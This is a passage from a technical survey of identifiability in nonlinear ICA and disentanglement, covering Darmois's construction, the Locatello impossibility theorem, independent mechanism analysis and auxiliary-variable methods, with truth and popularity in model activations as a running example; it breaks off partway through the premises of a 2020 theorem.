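Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing function. Their journal article on the subject followed in 1999. Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, review the proof, which generalises Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, the procedure that makes a list of vectors perpendicular one at a time. Suppose we already have m independent uniform components y₁, …, yₘ.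 We take the next observed variable x and set

yₘ₊₁ = P(X ≤ x | y₁, …, yₘ).

By the same argument, the new component is uniform and independent of all the earlier ones. After n steps, the n observed variables have become n independent components.

The review lists three ways to get different independent components from the same data: applying a linear transformation to the data first, rescaling each factor by its own nonlinear function, or transforming the finished components with any map of the unit cube onto itself that preserves the uniform distribution. Rescaling is harmless because it keeps the factors separate, but the other two can mix them.

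The order of the variables also affects the answer, as the Gaussian example showed. Fixing the order makes the answer unique. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) cites the result that, between two given distributions with positive densities, there is essentially only one map whose k-th output depends only on the first k variables and increases with the k-th. But the unique answer can still be wrong, as in the sensor example, where the percentile of the sum and the value z are the only uniform pair of this form for that order, and neither is a factor. Restricting the map to this form recovers the true factors only if the true mixing function has the same form.

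Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) observe in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that the construction also works when the true factors are dependent. If truth and popularity agreed on 90% of statements, a nonlinear method could still return perfectly independent components. Finding them would therefore not be evidence that independent factors had produced the data.

### The 2019 theorem

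Locatello and colleagues approached the problem from the other end. Their theorem has two premises:

1. There is more than one factor.
2. The factors have a joint density, and it is the product of their individual densities, so the factors are continuous and independent.

It concludes that infinitely many one-to-one maps m from the set of possible factor values onto itself have two properties. The scrambled factors m(s) have exactly the same distribution as s, and every partial derivative ∂mᵢ/∂sⱼ is nonzero at almost every point, so a small change in any one original factor changes all of the scrambled ones.

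The theorem requires at least two factors because a single factor has nothing to become entangled with. It places no restrictions on the mixing function f. A second model with factors m(s), where m is invertible, can produce exactly the same x by undoing m and then applying f. If the factors determine only the probabilities of different values of x, the second model can undo m and use the same probabilities.

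Now suppose a method has found a representation that is disentangled with respect to s. Locatello and colleagues point out that this representation is completely entangled with respect to m(s). Because the method's only input is x, it returns the same representation whichever model produced the data, and that representation is entangled for at least one of the two models. In a later summary, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues stress that the result holds even with infinite data, which is enough for simple supervised methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers to find the right answer.

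### The proof, with numbers

The proof uses the fact that rotating independent standard Gaussians doesn't change their distribution. Other distributions lack this symmetry, but we can convert any continuous factor to a Gaussian and back. Let Gᵢ be the cumulative distribution function of factor i. The map m has five steps:

1. Apply Gᵢ to each factor, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply Φ⁻¹ to each result, which makes it standard Gaussian.
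3. Multiply the vector by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries.
4. Apply Φ to each coordinate, which makes it uniform again.
5. Apply Gᵢ⁻¹ to each coordinate, which restores the factor's original distribution.

If the factors are already uniform, steps 1 and 5 have no effect. The table shows the steps applied to four pairs of uniform values when A is a 45-degree rotation.

| Original factors | As Gaussians | After the rotation | Scrambled factors |
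|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.6, 0.5) | (0.25, 0) | (0.18, 0.18) | (0.57, 0.57) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (−0.91, 0.91) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.50, 0.97) |

Only the first original factor differs between the first two rows, but both scrambled factors change. The scrambled factors are still independent and uniform, because steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 each act on one coordinate at a time, and step 3 turns independent standard Gaussians into independent standard Gaussians.

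By the chain rule, the derivative ∂mᵢ/∂sⱼ is the matrix entry Aᵢⱼ multiplied by positive numbers from the other steps, so it is nonzero whenever Aᵢⱼ is. The entanglement is therefore complete if A is an orthogonal matrix without zeros, and there are infinitely many of these. Locatello and colleagues use reflections of the form A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1. With two factors, they take v = (√α, √(1 − α)) for any α between 0 and 0.5. For example, α = 0.1 gives a matrix with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8). The range excludes α = 0.5 because that matrix would only swap the two factors and flip their signs.

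This is consistent with the linear theorem. For uniform factors, m bends the square of possible values in a way that no matrix can, so an analyst who knew that the mixing was linear could reject the scrambled model.

### Rotating by an angle that depends on the radius

When the factors are Gaussian, the map above is an ordinary rotation, and a linear probe could undo it. But a linear probe can't undo some other maps that preserve the Gaussian distribution. For two independent standard Gaussian factors, one such map rotates each point around the origin by 45° × r², where r is the point's distance from the origin. The point (1, 0) turns by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71), (1.41, 0) turns by 90 degrees to (0, 1.41), and (2, 0) turns by 180 degrees to (−2, 0). The line along which only the first factor varies becomes a spiral, which no linear map can straighten.

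The distribution doesn't change because the map only rotates each circle about its centre, and the Gaussian density is constant on each circle. In polar coordinates, the map leaves r unchanged and adds a function of r to the angle. The determinant of its derivative is 1, so the map preserves area.

In *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022), Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf give a version for uniform factors, which they credit to Hyvärinen and Pajunen. They rotate the points in a ball inside the unit cube by an angle that depends on the distance from the ball's center and goes to zero at its surface. Points outside the ball don't move. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) adapts the idea to factors whose density is flat in the middle and has Gaussian tails.

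Because of these local maps, partial knowledge of the factors may not help much. Buchholz and colleagues show that even if an analyst knew f exactly for all factor values near the edge of the cube, there would still be uncountably many ways to deform f smoothly in the interior without changing the distribution of the data. If truth were a continuous factor and nothing restricted the mixing, labels for the most clearly true and most clearly false statements would not determine the factor's value for the statements in between.

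The same problem arises with other factor distributions. Buchholz and colleagues note that, under mild regularity conditions, one can convert each factor to a uniform variable, apply a map that preserves the uniform distribution, and convert back. A single such map therefore gives a false solution for every factor distribution and mixing function.

### What the 2019 theorem adds

The 1999 and 2019 constructions are closely related. For uniform factors, the map in the 2019 proof and the local swirl both belong to the family of maps that preserve the uniform distribution on the cube, which appeared in the review of the 1999 proof. Hyvärinen and colleagues accordingly call the 1999 result a slight generalisation of Darmois's construction and the 2019 result a slight variation. Locatello and colleagues describe their theorem as perhaps unsurprising.

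Darmois's construction sometimes recovers the true factors. If x₁ equals s₁, and x₂ increases with s₂ for every value of s₁, then x₁ and the percentile rank of x₂ are the two true factors, apart from a change of scale. The 2019 theorem, by contrast, guarantees an entangled alternative for every mixing function. The entanglement involves every pair of coordinates, so the alternative fails even the informal definition of disentanglement. Researchers who were training networks to produce independent coordinates in the hope of disentangling images could apply the result directly to their methods.

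The theorem covers only independent factors, but Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result to hold for dependent ones. Gresele and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that Darmois's construction implies this for independent samples. The construction converts dependent factors into independent uniform ones. Scrambling these with any map that preserves the uniform distribution, then reversing the conversion, gives factors with different values but the original dependent distribution. So specifying how truth and popularity are correlated would not identify them either.

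### What neither result covers

Both results allow the mixing function to be any smooth, invertible function. If we know that the mixing function belongs to a smaller class, the scrambled model may fall outside that class, as it does in the linear case. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves identifiability for one such class and presents this as a challenge to the impossibility claims. Its theorem is consistent with the 2019 theorem because it adds an assumption, but it does challenge the looser claim that disentanglement without labels is hopeless.

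The results also assume that the data points are independent samples from a single distribution, a limit of Darmois's counterexample that Hyvärinen and colleagues emphasise. If the factors in a time series are independent of each other at all time lags, they satisfy further conditions that a scrambled pair may violate. This is why lagged covariances could reveal a rotation of Gaussian signals in the linear case. Auxiliary variables such as known time segments can exclude false solutions in a similar way.

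The 2019 theorem also requires factors with densities, so it does not cover a truth factor that is exactly +1 or −1. Suppose truth were the only two-valued factor, all the other factors varied continuously over a connected range, and there were no noise. The activations would form two separate clusters, one for true statements and one for false ones. A continuous, invertible map can't split a connected cluster, so any rival explanation of the same kind would have to divide the data in the same way, and truth would be identifiable up to sign.

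This no longer works with a second two-valued factor. If truth and negation are independent and both balanced, there are four clusters of equal size and three ways to divide them into two pairs. Any two of these divisions are independent, so the data don't show which two are the factors.

Finally, the theorem proves that a false solution exists, but a particular training method might still tend toward the true one. Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that makes learning possible in practice, and they trained more than 12,000 models to see how existing methods behaved. They conclude that a successful method needs an inductive bias toward certain solutions and a data set on which those solutions are the true ones.

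### Are the counterexamples contrived?

One could object that the false solutions are too contrived to take seriously. In the sensor example, the true model has the sensors reading a sum and a difference, while the rival model needs percentile ranks and a formula with two cases. *Independent mechanism analysis*, by Gresele and colleagues, makes the objection more precise and calls both kinds of false solution "non-generic". In a Darmois solution, the first observed variable depends on only one inferred component, the second on two, and so on, which would be an odd coincidence in most real systems. In the rotated solution, the mixing function contains the distribution functions of the factors, as if someone had adjusted the microphones in a room to suit the particular voices being recorded.

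Locatello and colleagues reply in their commentary that s and m(s) are equally plausible given the data. The inverse of m is a map of the same kind, with the rotation reversed. Someone who started with the scrambled factors m(s) and their mixing function would have to apply this inverse to get s. To them, f would seem to be the mixing function adjusted to the distribution of the factors.

We can still prefer one of the two models because its mixing function is simpler or less finely adjusted. This is often reasonable, but it adds an assumption, which must be stated precisely before it can exclude anything. Gresele and colleagues tested an existing criterion from causal inference, which requires the density of the factors to be uncorrelated with the logarithm of how much the mixing function locally expands or compresses volumes. If the factors are uniform, their density is constant and can't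 be correlated with anything. Darmois's construction produces uniform components, so its solutions always pass. Gresele and colleagues therefore proposed restricting the mixing function itself instead.

In some cases both models are natural. Simon and colleagues consider the position of a ball on a field, which we can describe either by two Cartesian coordinates or by a distance from the centre and an angle. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, only the Cartesian coordinates are independent. But if its positions form a round Gaussian cloud around the centre, the Cartesian coordinates are independent of each other, and so are the distance and the angle.

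Negation gives a similar example for truth. "Paris is not in Italy" is true and negated, while the underlying claim, "Paris is in Italy", is false. Suppose half the statements in a data set are true, half are negated, and the two properties are independent. We can describe each statement by whether it is negated and whether it is true, or by whether it is negated and whether the underlying claim is true. Both descriptions use two balanced, independent factors and contain the same information, and a language model could sensibly compute either one. A method that relied only on independence could return the truth of the underlying claim instead of the truth of the statement, and these are opposite in every negated sentence.

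## What inductive biases can supply

A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it return one model rather than another when both fit the data equally well. Locatello and colleagues concluded from their theorem that the bias leads to the right answer only if the true factors satisfy it.

In the correlated pair from the previous section, x₁ = (2s₁ + s₂)/√5 and x₂ = (s₁ + 2s₂)/√5, the factors s₁ and s₂ are independent standard Gaussians, so any rotation of them fits the data equally well. A method could choose among the rotations by requiring the columns of the mixing matrix to be perpendicular. The true columns, (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), are not perpendicular, so the method returns the wrong factors however much data it has. It returns (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, whose columns are (0.95, 0.95) and (0.32, −0.32). If those had been the true factors, the method would have been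 right, and the data would have had the same distribution.

### The 12,000-model experiment

In 2019, most methods for disentanglement without labels were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns each image into a Gaussian distribution over a short vector of learned factors, and the decoder turns a vector drawn from that distribution back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises encoder distributions that differ from a fixed prior, usually independent standard Gaussians.

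Locatello and colleagues compared six VAE variants. The β-VAE puts extra weight on staying close to the prior, and the AnnealedVAE gradually lets more information through the encoder. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence among the learned coordinates. Two versions of DIP-VAE penalise differences between the overall distribution of the learned factors and a prior with independent coordinates. They trained 12,600 models, running each variant at six regularisation strengths with 50 random seeds on seven image data sets. All had the same network architecture and ten learned coordinates. The true factors of the images were known, so the researchers could score every model on six measures of disentanglement.

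The researchers used regression to see what drove the scores. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance on average. Adding regularisation strength raised this to 59%, leaving 41% to the random seed. By this measure, method mattered more than strength but less than strength and seed combined. The score ranges of the six methods overlapped heavily, and a run with a good seed and a poor strength often beat one with a bad seed and a good strength.

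This would matter less if researchers could recognise the good runs. Locatello and colleagues tried several scores that need no labels, including reconstruction error and the dependence among the learned coordinates, but none tracked disentanglement consistently. They also used labels to find the method and strength that scored best for one seed, then compared a new model with those settings against a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the new model did at least as well.

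| Where the settings were tested | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Same data set, same measure | 80.7% |
| Same data set, different measure | 62.6% |
| Different data set, same measure | 59.3% |
| Different data set, different measure | 54.9% |

A useless rule would succeed about half the time, or slightly more because ties count as successes. Reaching 80.7% requires labels for the data set one wants to disentangle. Even with those labels, the rule only helps choose settings and can't separate good seeds from bad ones.

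Stronger regularisation generally reduced the correlations between coordinates of vectors sampled from the encoder. But researchers normally use the encoder's means as the representation, and the correlations between coordinates of the means generally increased, except in DIP-VAE-I, which penalises those correlations directly.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentanglement has a practical benefit. They divided each model's accuracy on a later task with 100 labelled examples by its accuracy with 10,000, and found that higher disentanglement scores did not reliably raise this ratio. They advise caution about this result because the models they studied didn't reliably produce disentangled representations.

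In their 2020 commentary, Locatello and colleagues were more positive about the uses of disentanglement, citing work on fairness, visual reasoning and robotics. They still knew of no reliable way to tell good runs from bad without supervision. They mentioned a heuristic by Duan and colleagues that selects stable models, and otherwise recommended using a few labels or weak supervision, such as pairs of related images. Stability alone can't show that the factors are right, since the tie-breaking method in the Gaussian example returns the same wrong pair every time.

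### Independent mechanism analysis

VAEs do recover the true factors on some data sets. One explanation builds on independent mechanism analysis, which Gresele and colleagues proposed in 2021. It assumes that the ways different sources affect the data are not adjusted to each other. For example, when several people talk in a room with several microphones, each person's effect on the recordings depends on where they stand, and usually nobody has adjusted these positions to each other or to the microphones. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) gives cinema loudspeakers as an exception, because engineers do adjust them to one another.

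The effect of factor i on the data is the vector of partial derivatives ∂f/∂sᵢ, which is column i of the Jacobian matrix J. If nature chose these directions independently in a space with many dimensions, they would be almost perpendicular. Independent mechanism analysis requires them to be exactly perpendicular at every point. Gresele and colleagues measure violations with the contrast

c(f, s) = Σᵢ log‖∂f/∂sᵢ‖ − log|det J(s)|.

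The determinant gives the volume of a slanted box whose edges are the columns, and the product of the column lengths gives the volume the box would have if its edges were perpendicular. The contrast is therefore zero when the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise. In the Gaussian example, both columns have length 1 and the determinant is 0.6, so the contrast is −log 0.6, or 0.51.

The contrast can distinguish Darmois's false solutions from the true one. In the earlier example with two uniform factors, the sensors read s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂. The columns are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the true solution has a contrast of 0. Darmois's construction kept the sum S and replaced the difference with its percentile rank z. When S is at most 1, the difference equals (2z − 1)S, so the columns for S and z are (1, 2z − 1) and (0, 2S). At the factor values (0.2, 0.6), these are (1, −0.5) and (0, 1.6),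 and the contrast is 0.11.

Gresele and colleagues prove that every Darmois solution has a positive contrast if the observed variables depend on each other. The construction always gives a triangular Jacobian. If the contrast were zero, the Jacobian's columns would be perpendicular, so the matrix would have to be diagonal. Each observed variable would then depend on a single component, and the observed variables would be independent. Gresele and colleagues also rule out the rotated solutions behind the 2019 theorem, but only when the mixing function preserves angles and the rotation mixes at least one non-Gaussian factor with others. When they added the contrast as a penalty in training, the learned factors matched the true ones better.

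### How a VAE penalises the contrast

*Embrace the Gap* (Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) shows that an ordinary VAE already has this penalty built in. Its encoder usually represents uncertainty about the factors with a Gaussian whose covariance matrix is diagonal, so it treats each factor separately. Suppose the decoder adds a little noise of variance 1/γ². The factor values that could have produced a given x then follow a narrow, roughly Gaussian distribution with covariance (JᵀJ)⁻¹/γ². The encoder can match this distribution only if JᵀJ is diagonal, which means that the columns of J are perpendicular.

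Otherwise the mismatch lowers the evidence lower bound (ELBO), the quantity that VAE training maximises. For the best possible encoder, Reizinger and colleagues prove that

ELBO = log p(x) − c(f, s) + a remainder that vanishes as the noise goes to zero.

The contrast appears because the best diagonal Gaussian has variances 1/(γ²‖∂f/∂sᵢ‖²), and its Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) from the cloud is exactly c. In the Gaussian example, log p(x) is the same for every rotation, but the penalty is 0.51 for the true factors and zero for the rotated pair. A VAE with very little noise would therefore select the wrong pair, as the tie-breaking rule did.

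The theorem assumes an invertible decoder with as many factors as observed variables, a smooth prior with independent coordinates, and an encoder flexible enough to reach the optimum. Images have far more pixels than factors, but experiments on them still agreed with the theory. The researchers trained VAEs on pictures of simple shapes that varied in position, size and colour. The best model's coordinates correlated with the true factors at 0.996 for horizontal position, 0.989 for both vertical position and colour, and 0.933 for size. In another test, with three synthetic factors, recovery was worse the further the true mixing function's columns were from perpendicular.

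The image data were a favourable case. Reizinger and colleagues chose factors for which earlier work suggested that the columns would be roughly perpendicular. They left out shape, because it is discrete, and rotation, because of symmetries. They speculate that they succeeded where the 2019 study did not because the earlier data sets lacked this property, which is plausible because some of those data sets vary both shape and rotation. A truth factor with only two values would also be discrete, so the theorem, which assumes a smooth prior, would not cover it.

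### Restricted classes of mixing functions

The penalty in a VAE discourages some solutions but doesn't rule them out. A stronger approach is to assume that the true mixing function belongs to a restricted class, then ask whether any other function in that class fits the data equally well but scrambles the latent factors. The table lists the main results.

| Mixing function | Assumptions about the factors | What the data determine |
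|---|---|---|
| Local isometry (preserves small distances) | Independent, non-Gaussian, each with a connected range | Factors up to order, sign and shift |
| Conformal map (preserves angles) | Independent, at most one Gaussian, mild conditions on densities | Factors up to order, sign, shift and one common scale |
| Perpendicular Jacobian columns | Independent | No full result, only local identifiability |
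| Volume-preserving map | Independent, even with known distributions | Not enough to separate the factors |
| Piecewise affine map | A mixture of Gaussians, possibly dependent | Factors up to an invertible linear map and a shift, or up to order, scale and shift under further conditions |
| Sparse dependence of observations on factors | Independent | Factors up to order and coordinate-wise reparametrisation |

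**Isometries and conformal maps.** Rolling up a sheet of paper is a local isometry from two dimensions to three, because it bends the sheet without stretching it. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, sketch a two-step proof of the theorem for isometries, which Horan, Richardson and Weiss published in 2021. Suppose f and f̃ are two isometric explanations of the same data. Applying f and then undoing f̃ maps a flat sheet to a flat sheet without stretching, so the combined map can only slide, turn or flip the sheet. Linear ICA can resolve the remaining rotation or reflection because the factors are not Gaussian.

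A conformal map may also stretch, as long as it stretches equally in all directions at each point. With three or more factors and equally many observed variables, this allows surprisingly little. Liouville proved in the 19th century that every such map has the form

f(x) = b + αA(x − a)/|x − a|^ε,

where A is orthogonal and ε is 0 or 2. If ε is 0, f only shifts, rotates, reflects and rescales. If ε is 2, it also turns space inside out around the point a, so that a point at distance 2 from a moves to distance 1/2 before rescaling. With two dimensions there are far more conformal maps, but Buchholz and colleagues prove identifiability there too if each factor has a bounded range and a density that stays between two positive limits.

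Preserving volume is a much weaker restriction than being conformal. Buchholz and colleagues compare conformal maps to moving a solid and volume-preserving maps to stirring a fluid. In four dimensions, the conformal condition imposes nine equations on the Jacobian at every point, while volume preservation imposes one. In three or more dimensions, a volume-preserving map can send any finite list of distinct points to any other list of distinct points of the same length, so knowing the factors for a few data points wouldn't determine them for the rest.

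Checking directly whether f is an isometry would require the true factors, but the assumption has a testable consequence when there are more observed variables than factors. Data that lie on a surface like a sphere can't come from an isometry, just as paper can't wrap around a ball without creasing. Data on a flat or rolled-up sheet don't confirm the assumption, though, because f could have stretched the factors unevenly within the sheet. Both theorems also exclude a truth factor that takes only the values −1 and +1, because its range isn't connected and it has no density.

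Small violations are less of a problem. Buchholz and Schölkopf measure how far the Jacobian is from a rotation, averaged over factor values. They prove that if this distance is small, the data still determine the factors up to a linear map and a small error. They also prove that ICA can still approximately recover independent factors from mixtures x = As + h(s), where h is a small nonlinear disturbance.

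**Perpendicular columns.** Independent mechanism analysis allows a much larger class of functions than the conformal maps, and some false solutions remain in it. When the ball's positions form a round Gaussian cloud, for example, the Cartesian and polar descriptions both have perpendicular columns, because moving outward is perpendicular to moving around the centre. Buchholz and colleagues regard such cases as exceptional and conjecture that typical models in this class are identifiable.

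They have proved a local version. If we know f near the edge of the factors' range, then no smooth deformation of f in the interior can preserve both the perpendicular columns and the distribution of the data. This rules out the local swirls from the previous section, but there may be other false solutions that no smooth deformation can reach. We can compute the contrast for a learned model, but a value of zero doesn't show that the true mixing function has perpendicular columns, because the wrong pair in the Gaussian example also has a contrast of zero.

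**Piecewise affine maps.** An affine map is a linear map plus a shift, and many neural networks compute functions that are affine on each of many small regions. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) studies such functions when the factors follow a mixture of Gaussians. The factors need not be independent, and the number of Gaussians can be unknown. The proof uses a small region where two competing explanations are both affine, so their factor distributions differ there only by an affine map. The density of a Gaussian mixture is analytic, which means its values in one small region determine it everywhere. The same affine map must therefore relate the two distributions as a whole.

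Allowing the factors to be dependent would be useful for truth and popularity, but recovering them only up to an arbitrary affine map does not identify which direction is truth. Kivva and colleagues add conditions on the mixture to recover the factors up to order, scale and shift. They see it as a strength that their models can approximate any data distribution, but this flexibility also makes their assumptions nearly impossible to refute with data.

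Buchholz and Schölkopf argue that it also makes the result brittle. A piecewise affine function can approximate the swirl from the previous section as closely as one likes, so a false solution can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from an acceptable one. They tested this with two Gaussian factors and a piecewise affine approximation of the swirl as the true mixing function. Although they started a VAE at the correct solution, training moved it to a simple rotation or reflection of the data. The theorem makes the factors identifiable up to a linear map for this mixing function, but the difference in fit was too small to overcome the VAE's bias toward simple maps.

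**Sparse dependence.** Zheng and colleagues instead restrict which observed variables depend on which factors. For every factor, some group of observed variables must have only that factor in common. For example, suppose x₁ depends on s₁ and s₂, x₂ on s₂ and s₃, and x₃ on s₁ and s₃. Then x₁ and x₃ share only s₁, x₁ and x₂ share only s₂, and x₂ and x₃ share only s₃. With two factors and two observed variables, the condition holds only if each variable depends on a single factor, so there is no mixing to undo.

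The theorem also assumes that f is smooth and invertible, that its derivatives vary enough, and that the analyst chooses a solution at least as sparse as the true one. Mixing the factors generally adds dependencies. In the three-variable example, the true Jacobian has six nonzero entries. If we replace s₁ and s₂ with two blends of them, x₂ and x₃ each depend on all three new factors, and the total rises to seven or eight. Sparsity can therefore distinguish the true factors from rotations of them even when the factors are Gaussian, a case where methods that rely on non-Gaussianity fail.

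In simulations that satisfied these assumptions, Zheng and colleagues recovered the factors better than a baseline did, and the advantage grew with the number of factors. On drawings of triangles, the learned coordinates appeared to control rotation, width, height and grey level. Zheng and colleagues also describe cases where the assumption fails, such as when microphones in a safari park are so close together that each records almost every animal.

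Finding a sparse solution doesn't verify the sparsity premise, because the true dependencies could be denser. The premise also depends on the choice of observed coordinates. Rotating the data preserves isometries and perpendicular columns but usually makes sparse dependencies dense. This premise therefore suits recordings from separate microphones better than activation vectors, unless the individual coordinates of those vectors have some special meaning.

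### ICA after an ordinary autoencoder

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, turn the two-step proof for isometries into a practical method. They train an ordinary autoencoder, then whiten its representation and apply linear ICA. An ordinary autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder like a VAE, but it doesn't sample from a distribution or compare that distribution with a prior.

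Researchers often treat statistical and structural identifiability as one property. A representation is statistically identifiable if separate training runs give the same result up to a simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if that result matches the true factors. One theorem about consistency between runs assumes that training determines the output of the whole network, and that the decoder changes small distances by a factor between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L. The representation is then consistent up to a rigid movement and an error proportional to √(2L + L²). This square root is about 0.14 if L is 0.01 and 0.46 if L is 0.1, so even a small distortion can matter. Under further technical conditions, ICA reduces the rigid movement to a reordering and sign changes, again with some error.

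Recovering the true factors also requires that they be independent and non-Gaussian, that the autoencoder reconstruct the data perfectly, and that the true mixing function itself distort distances only slightly. Nelson and colleagues illustrate the last condition with a white square moving across a black image. Each small step changes the same number of pixels, so the map from position to image is an isometry up to scale. They acknowledge that these distance conditions are hard to test in practice and test the predictions instead.

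In one test, they compared separately trained copies of the same kind of model. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the mean distance between matched representations was 0.219 after the best reordering of coordinates and 0.150 after the best rigid alignment with rescaling. ICA, which doesn't use the matching between the models, gave 0.202, closing 25% of the gap between those two values. For one pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their input, ICA closed 59% of the gap. These figures measure agreement between models, and two models could also agree because they share the same wrong factors.

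The disentanglement experiments used four image data sets with known factors. The table gives average scores out of 1. Modularity measures whether each learned coordinate depends on only one factor, explicitness whether the representation captures the factors fully, and compactness whether each factor occupies only one coordinate.

| Method | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
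| Autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| BioAE | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

ICA clearly improved the plain autoencoder, but its lead over the specialised methods is less secure. On modularity, ICA beat the β-VAE by 0.79 to 0.59 on Shapes3D, a set of simple synthetic scenes, but the average gap on the other three data sets was about 0.01. On MPI3D, a set of photographs of a real robot, β-TCVAE beat ICA by 0.51 to 0.44. Nelson and colleagues took the scores of the three specialised methods from an earlier paper by Hsu and colleagues and followed its testing protocol, but they left out latent quantization, the method that paper introduced. They also used labels to select the models, as the protocol prescribes, so the experiment doesn't show how to choose a good model without labels.

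Their last experiment used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. Such images vary with the laboratory, the microscope and the batch as well as the biology. A classifier was trained to distinguish cells with a disrupted gene from untreated cells, then tested on plates left out of training. Averaged over six genes, the AUROC was 0.69 with the original representation, 0.72 after whitening, and 0.73 after whitening and ICA. A random rotation of the whitened representation gave 0.70.

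The random rotation is a useful control because it loses no information. The classifier consisted of decision trees, which use one coordinate at a time, so it benefits when the relevant information lies along a few axes. ICA improved on whitening for all six genes, although whitening accounted for most of the gain each time. The biological signal also became more concentrated. In the original representation, the most useful quarter of the coordinates gave an AUROC 16% higher than the rest did. This advantage rose to 33% after whitening and 39% after ICA. Because the true biological factors are unknown, these results show how useful the new coordinates are, but not whether any of them matches a single factor.

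## Recovery with an auxiliary variable

Restrictions on the mixing function are hard to check because nobody observes the function. Another approach leaves the mixing function almost unrestricted but requires extra data. The analyst records an auxiliary variable u for each data point x, such as the time segment in which x occurred. If the factors' distributions change with u while the mixing function stays the same, most false solutions can't fit the data for every value of u.

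The earlier sensor example shows why. Darmois's construction gave a false solution that paired the sum of two uniform factors, s₁ + s₂, with a variable z, which equals s₁/(s₁ + s₂) when the sum is at most 1. In a second time segment, s₁ might range only from 0 to 0.5. Then z still ranges evenly from 0 to 1 when the sum is 0.4, but it can't exceed 0.5 when the sum is 1. The sum and z are therefore dependent in the new segment, so an analyst who assumes independent factors in every segment can reject this solution. Applying Darmois's construction to the second segment would give a different formula for z, and so a different mixing function. Hyvärinen and colleagues write in their review that the number of independence constraints is roughly multiplied by the number of segments.

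The factors need to be independent only within each segment. Suppose one source publishes mostly true and popular statements and another publishes mostly false and unpopular ones. Truth and popularity are then correlated in the pooled data, so ordinary ICA would fail, but they may still be independent within each source. This assumption fails if true statements tend to be more popular within a source.

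### From time segments to other auxiliary variables

According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, Sprekeler and colleagues (2014) probably gave the first identifiability proof for general nonlinear mixing. The proof required each factor to have a different autocorrelation pattern. In 2016, Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced time-contrastive learning, which instead uses changes in the factors' distributions over time. The method cuts a time series into segments, trains a neural network to predict which segment each data point came from, and applies linear ICA to the network's last hidden layer. The segment numbers serve as labels, so no human labeling is needed.

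Guessing the segment can unmix the factors because the best possible classifier computes differences between log densities, such as log p(x | segment 3) − log p(x | segment 0). Each log density contains the same correction for how f stretches volumes, so the correction cancels, leaving a sum with one term per factor. For zero-mean Gaussian factors with changing variances, each term is a multiple of sᵢ². The hidden layer must therefore contain the squares of the factors, possibly mixed by an unknown matrix. Linear ICA can undo this mixing if the factors are also independent in the pooled data. Khemakhem and colleagues note that the theory for this last step requires the number of segments to grow without limit, which is unrealistic when there are few.

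Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, replaced the time segment with any suitable observed quantity. Their examples include the recent history of a time series, the position of a pixel, a class label, the stimulus in a brain-imaging experiment, and a second view of the same event, such as the sound that accompanies an image. A network learns to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from shuffled pairs, in which u comes from a different data point. Its score has the form

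r(x, u) = Σᵢ ψᵢ(hᵢ(x), u),

so each learned coordinate hᵢ(x) interacts with u separately. With infinite data, the best score is log p(x | u) − log p(x), and the volume correction cancels here too.

The main theorem of Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner allows the factors to have almost any smooth distribution given u. It requires h to be invertible and the effect of u to be varied enough that, at every point, there are 2n + 1 values of u for which the first and second derivatives of the n log densities change in 2n linearly independent ways. The learned coordinates are then the true factors, up to order and coordinate-wise reparametrisation. They also prove that this condition fails whenever u changes only one statistic of each factor, as it does for zero-mean Gaussians with changing variance. A separate theorem covers such cases but leaves an unknown linear map. It was unclear how much of this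 ambiguity was inherent in the model and how much could be removed.

### The 2020 theorem

Khemakhem and colleagues answered much of this question with a model they called the identifiable VAE. The model is

x = f(s) + ε, with p(s | u) = Πᵢ [Qᵢ(sᵢ)/Zᵢ(u)] exp[Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(sᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)].

Here ε is noise, i runs over the n factors, and j runs from 1 to k. Given u, the factors are independent, and each has a distribution in an exponential family. Each factor has k statistics Tᵢⱼ, which are functions of the factor alone, and k parameters λᵢⱼ, which depend on u. Qᵢ is a baseline, and Zᵢ makes the density integrate to 1. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change with u, k is 2 and the statistics are s and s². For a zero-mean Gaussian whose variance changes with u, k is 1 and the statistic is s².

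The theorem has four premises:

1. The mixing function f is injective, meaning that two different settings of the factors never give the same noiseless output. There may be more observed variables than factors.
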